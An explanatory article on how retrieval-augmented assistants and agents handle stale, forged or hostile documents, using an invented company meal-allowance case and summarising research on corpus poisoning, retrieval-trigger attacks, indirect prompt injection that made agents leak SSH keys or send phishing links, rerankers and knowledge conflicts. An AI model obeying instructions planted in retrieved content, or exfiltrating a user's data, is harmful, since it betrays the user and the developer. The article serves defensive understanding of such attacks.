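# When language models trust retrieved content that is wrong, outdated or hostile

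## How retrieved content reaches a language model

A language model produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should follow the text before it. Most of what it can state about the world comes from its training on a very large body of writing. Researchers call this *parametric knowledge* because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anything else has to come from the *context*, which is all the text available to the model when it produces a response. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer Anthropic, compares the context to a working memory. The context holds the user's question, the developer's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and any documents that the system has fetched.

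A model's parametric knowledge ends at its training cutoff, the date its training data stops, and the model has no information about later events unless the context supplies it. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 as the cutoff for the company's current models, so a rule change from September 2026 is missing from all of them. Knowledge can also be unreliable before the cutoff, and Anthropic gives a separate date up to which a model's knowledge is reliable. A company's internal rules were probably never in the training data, whatever their date.

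Retraining a model every time a fact changes would be slow and expensive, so many systems look facts up instead. They search a *corpus*, the collection of documents open to them, and copy what they find into the model's context. Text that enters the context through a search or a tool, rather than from the user or the developer, is called *retrieved content*. Context windows have grown, and Anthropic's current models accept a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A large company's files still will not fit in one window, let alone the web, so the system has to select which text to include.

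Office software now routinely supplies language models with retrieved content. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* describes an assistant that draws on the user's emails, files, chats and meetings as well as the web, which Microsoft calls grounding. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* announced a similar search across workplace services such as Slack, SharePoint and Google Drive, and gave "How do I file an expense report?" as an example of a simple question people ask it.

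### The meal-allowance example

Consider a question of that sort. The example is invented, an illustration and not a reported incident. An employee about to travel asks the company's assistant how much she may spend on meals each day. The corpus that the assistant can search includes her mailbox and the company's shared folders, and four items in it bear on the question:

- the current travel policy, in force since September 2026, which sets the allowance at $75 a day;
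- an older travel policy from 2023, which sets it at $60 and which nobody has removed;
- a forged notice in a shared folder, made to look like the finance department's work, which puts it at $110;
- an email from outside the company about meals on business trips, containing text that a person opening it would not see, which directs the assistant to forward private messages to an outside address.

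The right answer is $75. The employee sees only her own question and the assistant's reply, perhaps with a link to a source.

### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

The usual method for answering such a question is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, in which the system retrieves documents for the question and places them in the model's context before the model answers. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which joined a text-generating model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia.

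Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues, for example, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Cutting can separate related facts, so the line that states when a policy took effect may land in a different passage from the line that states the amount. A model called an encoder then turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text and lies close to the embeddings of texts on similar subjects. The system stores these lists in an index.

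When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding too, and the *retriever*, the component that selects documents, compares it with the stored ones. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG and defences against them, write this step as follows (with slight changes of notation):

R(q, D) = Top-k { σ(E(q), E(D₁)), …, σ(E(q), E(Dₙ)) }

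Here q is the question, D is the corpus of documents D₁ to Dₙ, E is the encoder, and σ is a function that scores how similar two embeddings are. The retriever R returns the *top-k*, the k documents with the highest scores. The developer picks k, often a small number such as 5 or 10.

As a simplified example, suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with the employee's question at (0.6, 0.8) and the current travel policy at (0.8, 0.6). One common choice for σ is the dot product, which multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. The policy scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, while a notice about the car park, at (0.8, −0.6), scores 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, none of which has a simple meaning, but the calculation is the same. The 2023 policy is worded almost identically to the current one, so it gets almost the same embedding and score.

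The remaining step produces the answer:

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

F is the language model, also called the generator in this literature, and y is its answer. P is the prompt, the developer's instructions for using the documents. In practice, the software combines the question, documents and prompt into one text and passes it to the model.

The 2020 system handled its documents more strictly than this. In one of its two versions, it worked out how probable an answer was given each passage separately, and then added up the results, weighting each passage by its retrieval score:

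p(y | q) ≈ Σ p(z | q) × p(y | q, z), summed over the top-k passages z

A passage that matched the question poorly therefore had little effect on the answer. In the general form that Tran and colleagues give, the model receives the documents together and determines how much each should count, without a fixed rule.

Neither of the survey's two formulas accounts for whether a document is true, who wrote it, or when. The similarity function measures how closely a document's subject matches the query. Developers can add other criteria, and some do. OpenAI, for example, describes its company search as ranking sources "by recency and quality". Such additions need *provenance*, a record of where a document came from, who wrote it and when. Many files lack this record or carry an unreliable one.

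Lewis and colleagues listed, as one advantage of their design, that people can both read the index and write to it. Replacing the documents changes the system's answers without retraining. This is useful to the finance department, which can upload a new policy in September and have the assistant quote it the same day. Anyone else who can put a file in the folder can also change the assistant's answers. The 2020 paper did not discuss that possibility, though it acknowledged that Wikipedia, or any other outside source, would probably never be entirely factual.

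### Agents repeat the cycle

RAG in this basic form searches once and then answers, whereas an *agent* uses tools repeatedly. Willison (2025) defines the term in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.) A tool might be a file search, a web browser, a calendar or an email account.

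According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer specifies which operations are available, and the model emits a structured request for one of them, known as a *tool call*. Other software then carries out the request and returns the result to the conversation. *ReAct* (2022) described an early version of this cycle, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. Only the actions interact with the outside world, and their results inform the next round of reasoning.

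Tran and colleagues extend their formulas to cover this. At each step t of the task, the agent either stops and answers or goes round again:

zₜ = R(x, yₜ; D, Mₜ, T)

(yₜ₊₁, aₜ, mₜ) = F(x, yₜ, zₜ, oₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, mₜ)

The user's task is x, and yₜ is the state of the work so far. The retriever searches the documents D, a persistent memory Mₜ and the set of available tools T. The model combines the retrieved content zₜ with oₜ, the latest result from a tool or the environment. It then produces a new state of the work, an action aₜ and a note mₜ, which the update function U writes into memory.

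The term oₜ has no counterpart in basic RAG. When an agent opens a web page, its contents go into the context whether or not a retriever would have ranked them highly. Basic RAG also lacks memory. A false statement stored in memory can return in a later task, after people have forgotten which document it came from.

Suppose the employee instead asks the assistant to find the allowance, check her travel dates and submit the claim. It searches the shared folders, looks through her mailbox for the booking, opens the hotel's website to see whether breakfast is included, and fills in a form. Each result stays in the context. By the time the assistant reaches the form, its context may hold a company policy, a stranger's email, a commercial web page and some of the employee's private correspondence, all as one continuous text. The assistant also has tools that can send information out.

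### Three kinds of bad content

Much retrieved content is sound. Where it is not, the trouble takes three forms, and they call for different remedies.

Some text is mistaken or out of date without any attacker being involved. The 2023 policy is a *stale document*. It is genuine and was correct when the finance department issued it, but it has since been superseded. Microsoft warns Copilot's users that the assistant can give outdated answers if they point it at an earlier version of a file. Typing errors, abandoned drafts and honest misunderstandings also put wrong text into documents without an attacker. A search for forgeries will not find any of these problems. The stale policy, for example, has the right author and letterhead and a legitimate history.

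Other false text is meant to deceive. The forged notice is an example of *corpus poisoning*, which means adding documents to a corpus to make a system give false answers. The notice contains a wrong number in a convincing setting but no commands, so it works as evidence rather than as an instruction. The model is supposed to use numbers from finance notices. Whether it uses this one depends partly on how it resolves a *knowledge conflict*, a disagreement between two documents or between a document and the model's parametric knowledge.

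The email's hidden text gives an order and makes no claim about meal allowances, so there is nothing in it to check against the facts. This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in content that a model will retrieve, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the user or the developer. This can work because an agent processes outside content in the same context as the user's request and cannot reliably tell whose instructions are whose (*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, 2026). Tran and colleagues make the same distinction between documents that serve as misleading evidence and documents that carry instructions, although an attacker may well put both in one file.

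Commands in retrieved documents can be legitimate. Travel policies are full of them (keep your receipts, submit within thirty days), and users sometimes deliberately give a document authority, as when someone asks an assistant to follow the recipe on a web page. The email is a problem because its author has no authority to direct the employee's assistant, and the wording alone may not reveal that.

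### Where trust is extended without a check

The basic design described above trusts a bad document at four points before the document does harm: admission, selection, belief and action.

Admission is the entry of a document into the corpus. Tran and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to be able to add documents but not read or delete existing ones. Anyone who edits a public web page that a system collects is in roughly that position. A mailbox is even more open, since a stranger needs only the address to add a message. Microsoft and OpenAI both state that their assistants use only material that the user already has permission to open. This safeguard controls who can read a document but does not ensure that the document is right, so an assistant can still use a forged notice from a folder that the employee has permission to open.

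At the selection stage, the retriever picks the k documents that most resemble the question. All four items in the example are about travel meals, so all four are good candidates. If k is small, the retriever could pick some of the others and leave out the current policy.

Here, a model "believes" a statement in a document if its answer treats the statement as true. The developer can write into the prompt P that the model should prefer the newest policy, but this helps only if the passages show their dates and the model follows the instruction. After that, the user has to check the answer. Microsoft advises people to review the sources and confirm critical details before acting on them. A link to the 2023 policy might show the user that the answer is outdated, but a link to the forged notice would help less because the notice looks official.

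Action happens when a tool call takes effect. In the basic loop, the model emits a request and the surrounding software runs it. Nothing in the request indicates whether the user or an email prompted it. Because the software is separate from the model, a developer can add a check before the request runs, such as asking the employee to confirm before anything leaves the company.

A bad document can do damage without passing all four points. The stale policy does harm as soon as the assistant answers $60, even though no tool is involved. The email can do harm without being believed. The assistant might report the correct $75, with a link to the current policy, and in the same task forward her messages to a stranger. That answer would show no sign of the *exfiltration*, the moving of private data to someone who should not have it.

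## How a search system picks documents, good or bad

A hostile email can affect a model only after its text enters the model's context. Unless an agent opens the email directly, the retriever has to select it from a corpus that may hold millions of documents.

### Cosine similarity and the top-k cut

Most systems compare embeddings by *cosine similarity*, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, treated as arrows, and ignores how long the arrows are:

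sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, and the bottom is the product of the two lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1, where 1 means the arrows point the same way. The two-number embeddings in the car-park example all had length 1, so their dot products were already cosines.

*Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) points out that because the encoder processes questions and documents separately, a system can compute similarities without running a model on every question-document pair. The drawback is that the encoder reduces each passage to a list of numbers before anyone has asked the question.

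The top-k cut sets no minimum score in the basic design, so a document enters the context whenever fewer than k others score higher. With invented scores and k = 3, the four items about meal allowances might rank like this:

| Document | Similarity to the question | Rank | In the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged notice ($110) | 0.88 | 1 | Yes |
| 2023 policy ($60) | 0.86 | 2 | Yes |
| Current policy ($75) | 0.84 | 3 | Yes |
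| Email with hidden instructions | 0.81 | 4 | No |

The forged notice ranks first because its author worded it to match the question employees ask, while the two policies cover the allowance alongside rules about hotels and receipts. The order of the two policies depends on chance differences in wording. The model receives three different amounts, and only one is correct.

If the email's score rose from 0.81 to 0.85, the email would rank third and push the current policy out. The context would then hold two wrong amounts and an order to forward private messages. Raising k to 4 would keep the policy, but it would also include the email even at its original score.

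### What the score leaves out

Encoders learn from examples of questions and matching passages. Training moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart, but it does not reward a true passage over a false one on the same subject.

Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, measured the consequence on 12 publicly available search models. Each test item gave the opening of a factual text and four possible continuations, one true and three with a single small error. The embedding models typically placed the true continuation closest to the opening in 25–35% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. The language models they were built from scored 60–70%, judged by which continuation they assigned the highest probability. When the researchers reworded the true continuations to resemble the opening less, one of the best embedding models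 got right only about 30% of the items it had previously got right. The test is harsh because the false continuations differ from the true one by only a word or two, but the company's two travel policies differ just as little. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes the general problem that when many near-identical texts are close to a question, embedding similarity may fail to tell them apart.

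The score can partly reflect what the underlying model has learned about the facts. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) compared pairs of sentences that were identical except for the answer. Eight retrievers tended to favour the answer that the underlying model already rated as likelier, and stronger preferences went with larger gaps in the score (correlations of 0.21 to 0.52). This tendency may help with settled facts, but the researchers warn that it can bring up the stale answer once a fact changes. They tested only short template sentences, not real outdated documents. The effect should matter less for a company's internal rules, which the model is unlikely to have learned.

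Embedding search also handles dates poorly. The encoder processes any date that appears in a passage, but cosine similarity has no built-in way to tell older from newer. *TEMPS* (2026) describes how retrieval then returns documents that match the query's meaning but come from the wrong time. A developer can store a timestamp with each embedding and add a recency term to the score, as *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) proposes.

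Authorship needs a similar addition. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each similarity score by a reliability weight λ for the type of source:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

This raised precision among the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72 on a corpus of 120 health documents, where metadata showed which sources had low credibility. If the company weighted outside email at 0.8 and finance documents at 1, the hostile email's score would drop from 0.81 to about 0.65. The forged notice, filed as a finance document, would stay at 0.88.

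### Making a hostile text rank

Most earlier studies of indirect prompt injection began with the hostile text already in the model's context. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues tested whether the text would reach the context. They used 11 standard test corpora, covering subjects from finance to biomedicine, the largest with 8.8 million documents. From each corpus they took 100 natural questions, added one hostile text per question, and checked whether that text ranked in the top five results.

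Plain injected instructions were never retrieved from any corpus. An order to ignore other information and reply "Yes" has little to do with the subject of a question, so genuine documents easily outscore it. Even an earlier technique that put harmless company introductions before the instructions had a retrieval rate of practically zero in this setting.

The researchers therefore split the hostile text into two parts. The *attack fragment* contains the instructions that do the harm. The *trigger fragment*, a short string of words or parts of words placed in front of it, serves only to get the whole text retrieved. Its quality is the similarity that it produces:

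f(x) = sim(E(q), E(x ‖ D_adv))

Here x is the trigger, D_adv is the attack fragment, ‖ joins the two, and E is the encoder. The joined text enters the top five if f(x) exceeds the fifth-best score among the genuine documents. An automated search finds a suitable trigger using only the embeddings that the service returns, so the attacker does not need to see inside the encoder or read the corpus. The attacker can also reuse a trigger with other attack fragments, because it raised their similarity to the question.

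With triggers of five to ten tokens, the retrieval rate came close to 100% on seven of the corpora. On two others, MS MARCO (web passages) and ArguAna (debating arguments), it typically passed 80% only with about 15 tokens. On a single corpus of financial questions, the attack reached 100% on seven of the eight embedding models tested and 90% on OpenAI's. Finding a trigger cost $0.21 per question with the cheaper commercial services and at most $0.76.

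Competition from genuine documents affected whether the attack worked, but the size of the corpus made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of 0.75 where the attack worked and 0.82 where it failed. So a question that a company answers in a single policy is probably easier to attack than one that dozens of good documents cover.

An attacker has to anticipate the question, although rewording it lowered retrieval by less than ten points on most corpora. A wrong guess about the embedding model can lower retrieval much more. Triggers built for the other seven models reached the top five results with OpenAI's model in 0–30% of cases, while triggers built for OpenAI's model averaged 74% across all eight.

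*NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) independently found the same weakness using unreadable strings of symbols and letter fragments that contain none of the question's words. After optimisation, the strings' average score beat that of the best relevant passage in 32 of 35 combinations of corpus and retriever. Random strings almost never succeeded, so chance does not explain the result. The attack was again least effective on ArguAna. It was also least effective against ColBERTv2, a retriever that stores many embeddings per passage and compares question and text in finer detail. With ColBERTv2, the relevant passages kept the higher average on five of seven corpora.

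### From retrieval to leaked keys

An injection needs more than retrieval to succeed, and Chang and colleagues also tested what agents did after retrieving a hostile email. They gave agents an employee's mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public archive of real company email, and ten questions the employee might ask. For each question, they planted one hostile email containing instructions to run a program that would send out the user's SSH keys, which are files used to log in to other computers.

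In a system of several agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, the keys leaked in 72% of trials with the trigger alone. Adding the user's question to the email raised this to 80%. A single GPT-4o agent with the same tools leaked them in 2–4% of trials. The researchers suggest that dividing the work removed a safeguard, because the agent that runs code got the program from another agent, without the email or the user's request. Attacks on the single agent succeeded far more often when they used routine email functions. It sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92–98% of trials.

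GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these leak rates are a poor guide to current models. The retrieval rates depend on the embedding model, so they would be the same whichever language model read the results.

The team tried three defences at the search step: rewording the question, filtering out text that a language model rates as improbable, and masking random tokens. None gave lasting protection, and the first two failed once the team adapted its attack. The team did not test its triggers against keyword matching or rerankers, which are both common additions to embedding search.

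### Adding keyword search

Many systems combine embeddings with BM25, a standard method that scores documents by the words they share with the question. A trigger that works only on the embedding gains little from it. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, scaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 and mixed them:

score(q, d) = α × v(q, d) + (1 − α) × b(q, d)

where v is the embedding score, b the keyword score and α the weight on embeddings. The attack planted pairs of documents that both had to reach the top five. On 67,941 posts from a computer security forum, it succeeded in 19 of 50 attempts against embeddings alone and in none against the mixture.

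An attack aimed at both scores still succeeded in 20–44% of attempts, on a smaller sample of 2,000 posts. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, both planted documents surfaced in all 25 trials despite the mixture, with or without keywords. Thornton counts those trials as failed attacks because the documents also surfaced for harmless questions, which makes them easier to notice, but the documents would still have been in the model's context.

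### Rerankers

A *reranker* is a second, slower model that rescores the retriever's candidates. It reads the question and a document together, so it can check whether the document makes sense as a reply, while the retriever only compares two lists of numbers. The system cannot compute the reranker's scores in advance, and running the model on millions of documents for every question would take too long. Typically, the retriever fetches 100 candidates and the reranker cuts them to five.

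Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, measured how much reranking protects against poisoning. They used 500 questions that people had typed into Google, with Wikipedia as the corpus, and planted five false documents for each question. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, wrote the answers. They ran several known attacks, including PoisonedRAG, which places the question in front of a false answer. The attack success rate is the share of questions for which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer.

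| Planted text | Success without reranker | Success with reranker |
|---|---|---|
| False answer with the question in front | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| False answer presented as an update to the true one | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| The same, rewritten fluently by a language model | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| Direct instruction to give the false answer | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary false text, not adapted for search | 37.0% | 27.6% |

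The reranker also raised accuracy from 33.4% to 37.4% when nobody was attacking the system. It reduced the success of poisoning most for crude texts and least for ordinary misinformation, which has no awkward insertions to reveal it.

Two steps contributed to these results. The researchers trained the reranker further on 1,000 other questions from the same collection, using only genuine documents. They also appended the question to every candidate, so that a planted text gained no advantage by containing it. A developer who uses a ready-made reranker without either step should not expect the same protection.

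Yang and colleagues then wrote planted texts designed to rank well with the reranker. Fluent, confident passages that stayed on the question succeeded in 63.0% of cases. Changing about 1% of the characters raised this to 72.2%, though this required access to the reranker or a similar model. Planting just one of these refined documents per question succeeded in 58.6% of cases. Fetching more candidates gave some protection. The unrefined passages succeeded in 76.4% of cases when the reranker chose from 40 documents, compared with 63.0% when it chose from 100.

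The forged meal notice closely fits this description because it is short, sounds official and answers the question directly. A reranker scores relevance, as the retriever does. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, rerankers were also worse at identifying the true statement than the language models they were built on.

A reranker that is itself a general-purpose language model is also open to prompt injection. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) examines how an instruction inside one candidate can make such a reranker rank that candidate higher. Relevance can serve as a defence, because injected commands usually have little to do with the question. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) built a reranker on this principle in *MINE*, and report that it balanced accuracy and security better than the other training-free defences they compared, including when the attacker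 adapts to it. A reranker might well penalise the triggers of Chang and colleagues too, because they read as gibberish, but neither that team nor Yang's tested the combination.

### Private collections and the open web

Web search engines use much more than similarity of meaning. Google's *How results are automatically generated* lists the words of the query, the relevance and usability of pages, the expertise of sources, and the user's location and settings. The weight of each factor depends on the query, so freshness matters more for some queries than for others. PageRank, Google's original system for ranking pages by the links between them, is still one of its core systems.

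Several of these signals don't depend on the text that an attacker writes. A trigger fragment can change a page's embedding, but it cannot supply links from established sites, although spammers have other ways to manufacture those. The near-100% retrieval rates therefore apply to systems that rank by embeddings alone, as a company assistant or a mailbox search might. They are little evidence of how often a hostile page would reach the top of Google's results.

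In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested conditions somewhat closer to those of the web. They hid instructions in pages made with familiar search-spam techniques, such as repeating the question's words in the title, and added them to a corpus of 5,183 scientific abstracts. The pages reached the top ten in 94% of cases under keyword search and in 84.5% under latent semantic analysis, an older statistical method of matching by meaning. These rates are consistent with the zero that Chang's team found for plain instructions, because the spam pages included text on the subject of the question. A filter that scored pages for relevance, signs of spam and likely instructions cut the rates to 14–16%, while wrongly withholding about 0.6% of clean results. The attackers in this test did not adapt to the filter.

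Planted documents reached the top ten, but in a follow-up with two small language models, the researchers confirmed no case in which a model carried out the planted instruction. Their corpus also lacked the link, freshness and publisher reputation signals that distinguish web search engines, so the 94% figure is not an estimate for the web.

A private collection may have few links to count, but its owner can control and record who writes to a folder. The owner has less control over a mailbox, and a ranking signal borrowed from web search can backfire there. For example, the hostile email may have arrived this morning, while the current travel policy dates from September, so favoring recent documents would raise the email's rank.

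## How a model weighs a document against what it already knows

When a document in the context contradicts a model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training, the model may follow either one. For example, if a passage states that Lyon is the capital of France and the user asks for the capital, the model may answer Lyon or Paris. This knowledge conflict can lead to two opposite errors. The model can follow a wrong document when it would have answered correctly without it, or it can keep its own wrong answer when the document is right.

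Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured both errors with one test. Write r(q) for the model's answer to question q alone, and r(q | c) for its answer with document c in the context:

context bias = Pr[ r(q | c) is wrong, given that c is wrong and r(q) is right ]

prior bias = Pr[ r(q | c) is wrong, given that c is right and r(q) is wrong ]

A model that ignored every document would score perfectly on the first measure and fail completely on the second, so neither score is very informative on its own.

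### Early findings

The first researchers to study this worried mostly that models would ignore documents. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answers in passages with other names, so that in one passage about the First World War, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. Their models still gave the memorised answer in up to 20% of cases on one set of questions and up to 75% on a set about news. The researchers counted the memorised answer, "Germany", as a mistake because a passage that contradicts the model's memory might be more up to date. Training on altered passages made this mistake very rare, but it also taught the model to repeat false answers from the passage, such as "Taiwan".

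*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models could be either very receptive to documents or very stubborn, depending on how the conflicting information was presented. In *ClashEval* (2024), a test of 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, news and Olympic records, the commercial models of the time tended to favour the document. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the document in 60.8% of cases where the model was right and the document was wrong. It kept its own answer in only 4.1% of cases where that answer was wrong and the document was right. For Claude Opus, the figures were 31.3% and 4.2%.

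In one example from the test, the maximum daily dose of a sedating drug was 30 mg, but GPT-4o on its own answered 20. Given the correct document, it changed its answer to 30. Given a document altered to 45 mg, it answered 45, but at 300 mg it went back to 20. Across the test, models followed a document less often the further its value was from the truth, and less often when they were confident of their own answer. Models are therefore most likely to accept plausible errors, such as a meal allowance of $110.

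### Damaged documents under controlled conditions

The fullest recent measurement comes from Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*. They started from 14,042 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, taken from a widely used collection called MMLU. Each question became a short reference article that states the correct answer. A small language model, Claude 3 Haiku, then wrote twelve damaged versions of each article, covering four kinds of corruption at three levels of severity:

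- *factual corruption* replaces the correct answer with a plausible wrong one;
- *contradiction* leaves the correct answer in place and adds a statement that a different one is correct;
- a *numeric typo* drops, adds or swaps a digit, while the letter of the correct option stays the same;
- *relevance poisoning* adds two or three sentences on something else.

Five models answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions, for a total of 52,500 evaluations. The conditions were no documents, clean documents, each of the twelve kinds of damaged documents, and everything mixed together. The retriever supplied five documents each time, and the prompt did not warn that any of them might be wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three severities.

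| Model | No documents | Clean | Factual corruption | Contradiction | Numeric typo | Off-topic text | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 92.2 | 98.2 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 92.5 | 99.0 | 81.6 |
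| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 88.6 | 94.0 | 74.7 |

Without documents, the best of the five models scores twice as high as the worst, but with clean documents they all score almost the same. When the documents are corrupted with false facts, the gap between the best and worst models is more than 47 points. Qwen3-32B scores higher than Opus 4.6 without documents but far lower with false ones, so a model's own knowledge of a subject is a poor predictor of how well it resists a false document about it.

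Severity mattered less than the kind of damage, except that moderate contradictions did more harm than either subtle or obvious ones for four of the five models. Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% with moderate contradictions, 55.7% with subtle ones and 56.1% with obvious ones. Moderate contradictions may be both confident and plausible enough to mislead, since the subtle versions hedge their false claim and the obvious ones assert it boldly, but this is a guess. A language model assigned the severity levels, no person checked them, and for some of the models the difference was within the margin of error.

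In the mixed condition, Opus 4.6 kept 95% accuracy even though about 79% of the retrieved documents were damaged. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because half of the kinds of damage leave the correct answer intact and the five documents often included clean copies. Even so, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B did slightly worse in this condition than with no documents.

The test also understates the harm from typing errors. In a multiple-choice exam the model can pick the right letter despite a garbled figure, but an employee who reads $750 instead of $75 is misinformed. Other limits affect all these numbers. One model wrote every error, and it belongs to the same family as two of the models tested. The companies hosting the five models also serve them in different ways. The newest of the five dates from February 2026, so the ranking of kinds of damage is probably a better guide to current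 systems than the percentages are.

### The break-even point

From these figures one can work out how much corruption a system can stand before it would do better without retrieval. Suppose a share p of questions meets only factually corrupted documents, and all other questions meet clean ones. Accuracy with retrieval is then

(1 − p) × clean + p × corrupted

and retrieval helps as long as

p < (clean − unaided) / (clean − corrupted)

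For Claude Sonnet 4, this gives (99.4 − 86.7) / (99.4 − 52.2) = 12.7 / 47.2, or about 27%. The next table repeats the calculation for the other models. It also shows separately how many percentage points clean documents add to each model's unaided score and how many corrupted ones subtract from it.

| Model | Gain from clean documents | Loss from corrupted documents | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
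| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 15.1 | 79% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 34.5 | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.9 | 53.2 | 24% |

Llama tolerates far more corruption than Sonnet because it has fewer correct answers to lose. It answers only 42.3% of the questions correctly without documents, and guessing among four options would give 25%. False documents can lower its score by about 15 points, while clean ones raise it by 56. Sonnet answers most questions correctly without help, so clean documents add little and false ones can overturn many correct answers. Opus 4.6 has the highest break-even point of all, but for a different reason, since false documents barely lower its score below its unaided level.

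A model can have a high break-even point and still be unreliable. If half of all questions came with corrupted documents, Llama would score 62.9% and Sonnet 75.8%. Sonnet would still be the better choice, even though retrieval would have lowered its accuracy by 11 points and raised Llama's by 21.

The calculation depends on the exam. The clean articles state the answer outright, which real documents often fail to do, so the gain from retrieval looks larger. But the questions are public and probably appeared in the models' training data, which raises the unaided scores and makes the gain look smaller. For questions about a company's internal rules, such as its travel allowance, a model that never saw the policy will almost never answer correctly unaided, so the formula would favour retrieval at nearly any level of corruption.

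That conclusion treats a wrong answer as no worse than a missing one. Suppose instead that a correct answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs w. If clean documents always lead to correct answers and corrupted ones to wrong answers, retrieval is worth having only while

p < 1 / (1 + w)

If giving an employee the wrong allowance does nine times as much harm as giving the right one does good, the limit is 10%.

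### Wording, earlier answers and instructions

The wording of a false claim can affect how much it influences a model. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) turned 3,462 facts into falsehoods and worded each falsehood in 19 ways. They then asked 18 open models whether the false version was true and whether the original fact was. Commands to remember the claim, formal language and appeals to authority persuaded the models more often. A forged finance notice usually contains the last two. Weak expressions such as "might be" and reports of what somebody else believes persuaded the models less. Larger models were persuaded less often than smaller ones.

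In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, most of them about films, books and similar works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the false answer in 97–100% of cases, even for famous subjects. Because the false sentence was in the user's own message, the models might reasonably have taken it as a premise, so these rates may not apply to retrieved files.

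In a second version, the models first answered on their own and saw the false sentence only in the next turn. They adopted the false answer less often, especially on famous subjects. Claude changed to the false answer in 95.3% of cases about obscure subjects and 71.7% of cases about famous ones, and GPT-5.5's results were almost identical.

Direct instructions had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the false sentence every time when they were instructed to rely only on the document. When they were instructed to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5 and 7.6% for Claude, but only to 50.6% for Llama 4 Maverick and 70.8% for DeepSeek V3. The experiment included no correct documents, so it doesn't show how many valid corrections a model would reject after the same warning.

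### A direction inside the model

Researchers can also shift the choice without changing the prompt. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, looking for a pattern in the activations that distinguishes answers based on memory from those based on a document.

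They gave each model pairs of prompts. One prompt was a question alone, and the other was the same question after a false passage. They kept the pairs where the model answered correctly alone and then switched to the false answer. For each layer they averaged the activations at the end of the prompt over all the pairs, and chose the layer at which the two averages pointed in the most different directions. Subtracting one average from the other at that layer gives a direction:

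v = average(question alone) − average(question with false passage)

While the model answers a new question, the researchers add a multiple of this direction to its activations:

h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the original list of activations and α sets the strength. A positive α moves the model towards its own knowledge, and a negative α moves it towards the document.

On a test made of swapped answers, Llama 3.1 8B answered from memory in 33.7% of cases without steering and in 56.8% when steered towards memory. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 32.8% to 80.9%. The steering direction also worked on other data sets, with a different style of passage and different kinds of facts. The text itself still mattered. As the researchers strengthened the false evidence, the rate at which Llama followed it without steering rose from 49.4% to 73.5%.

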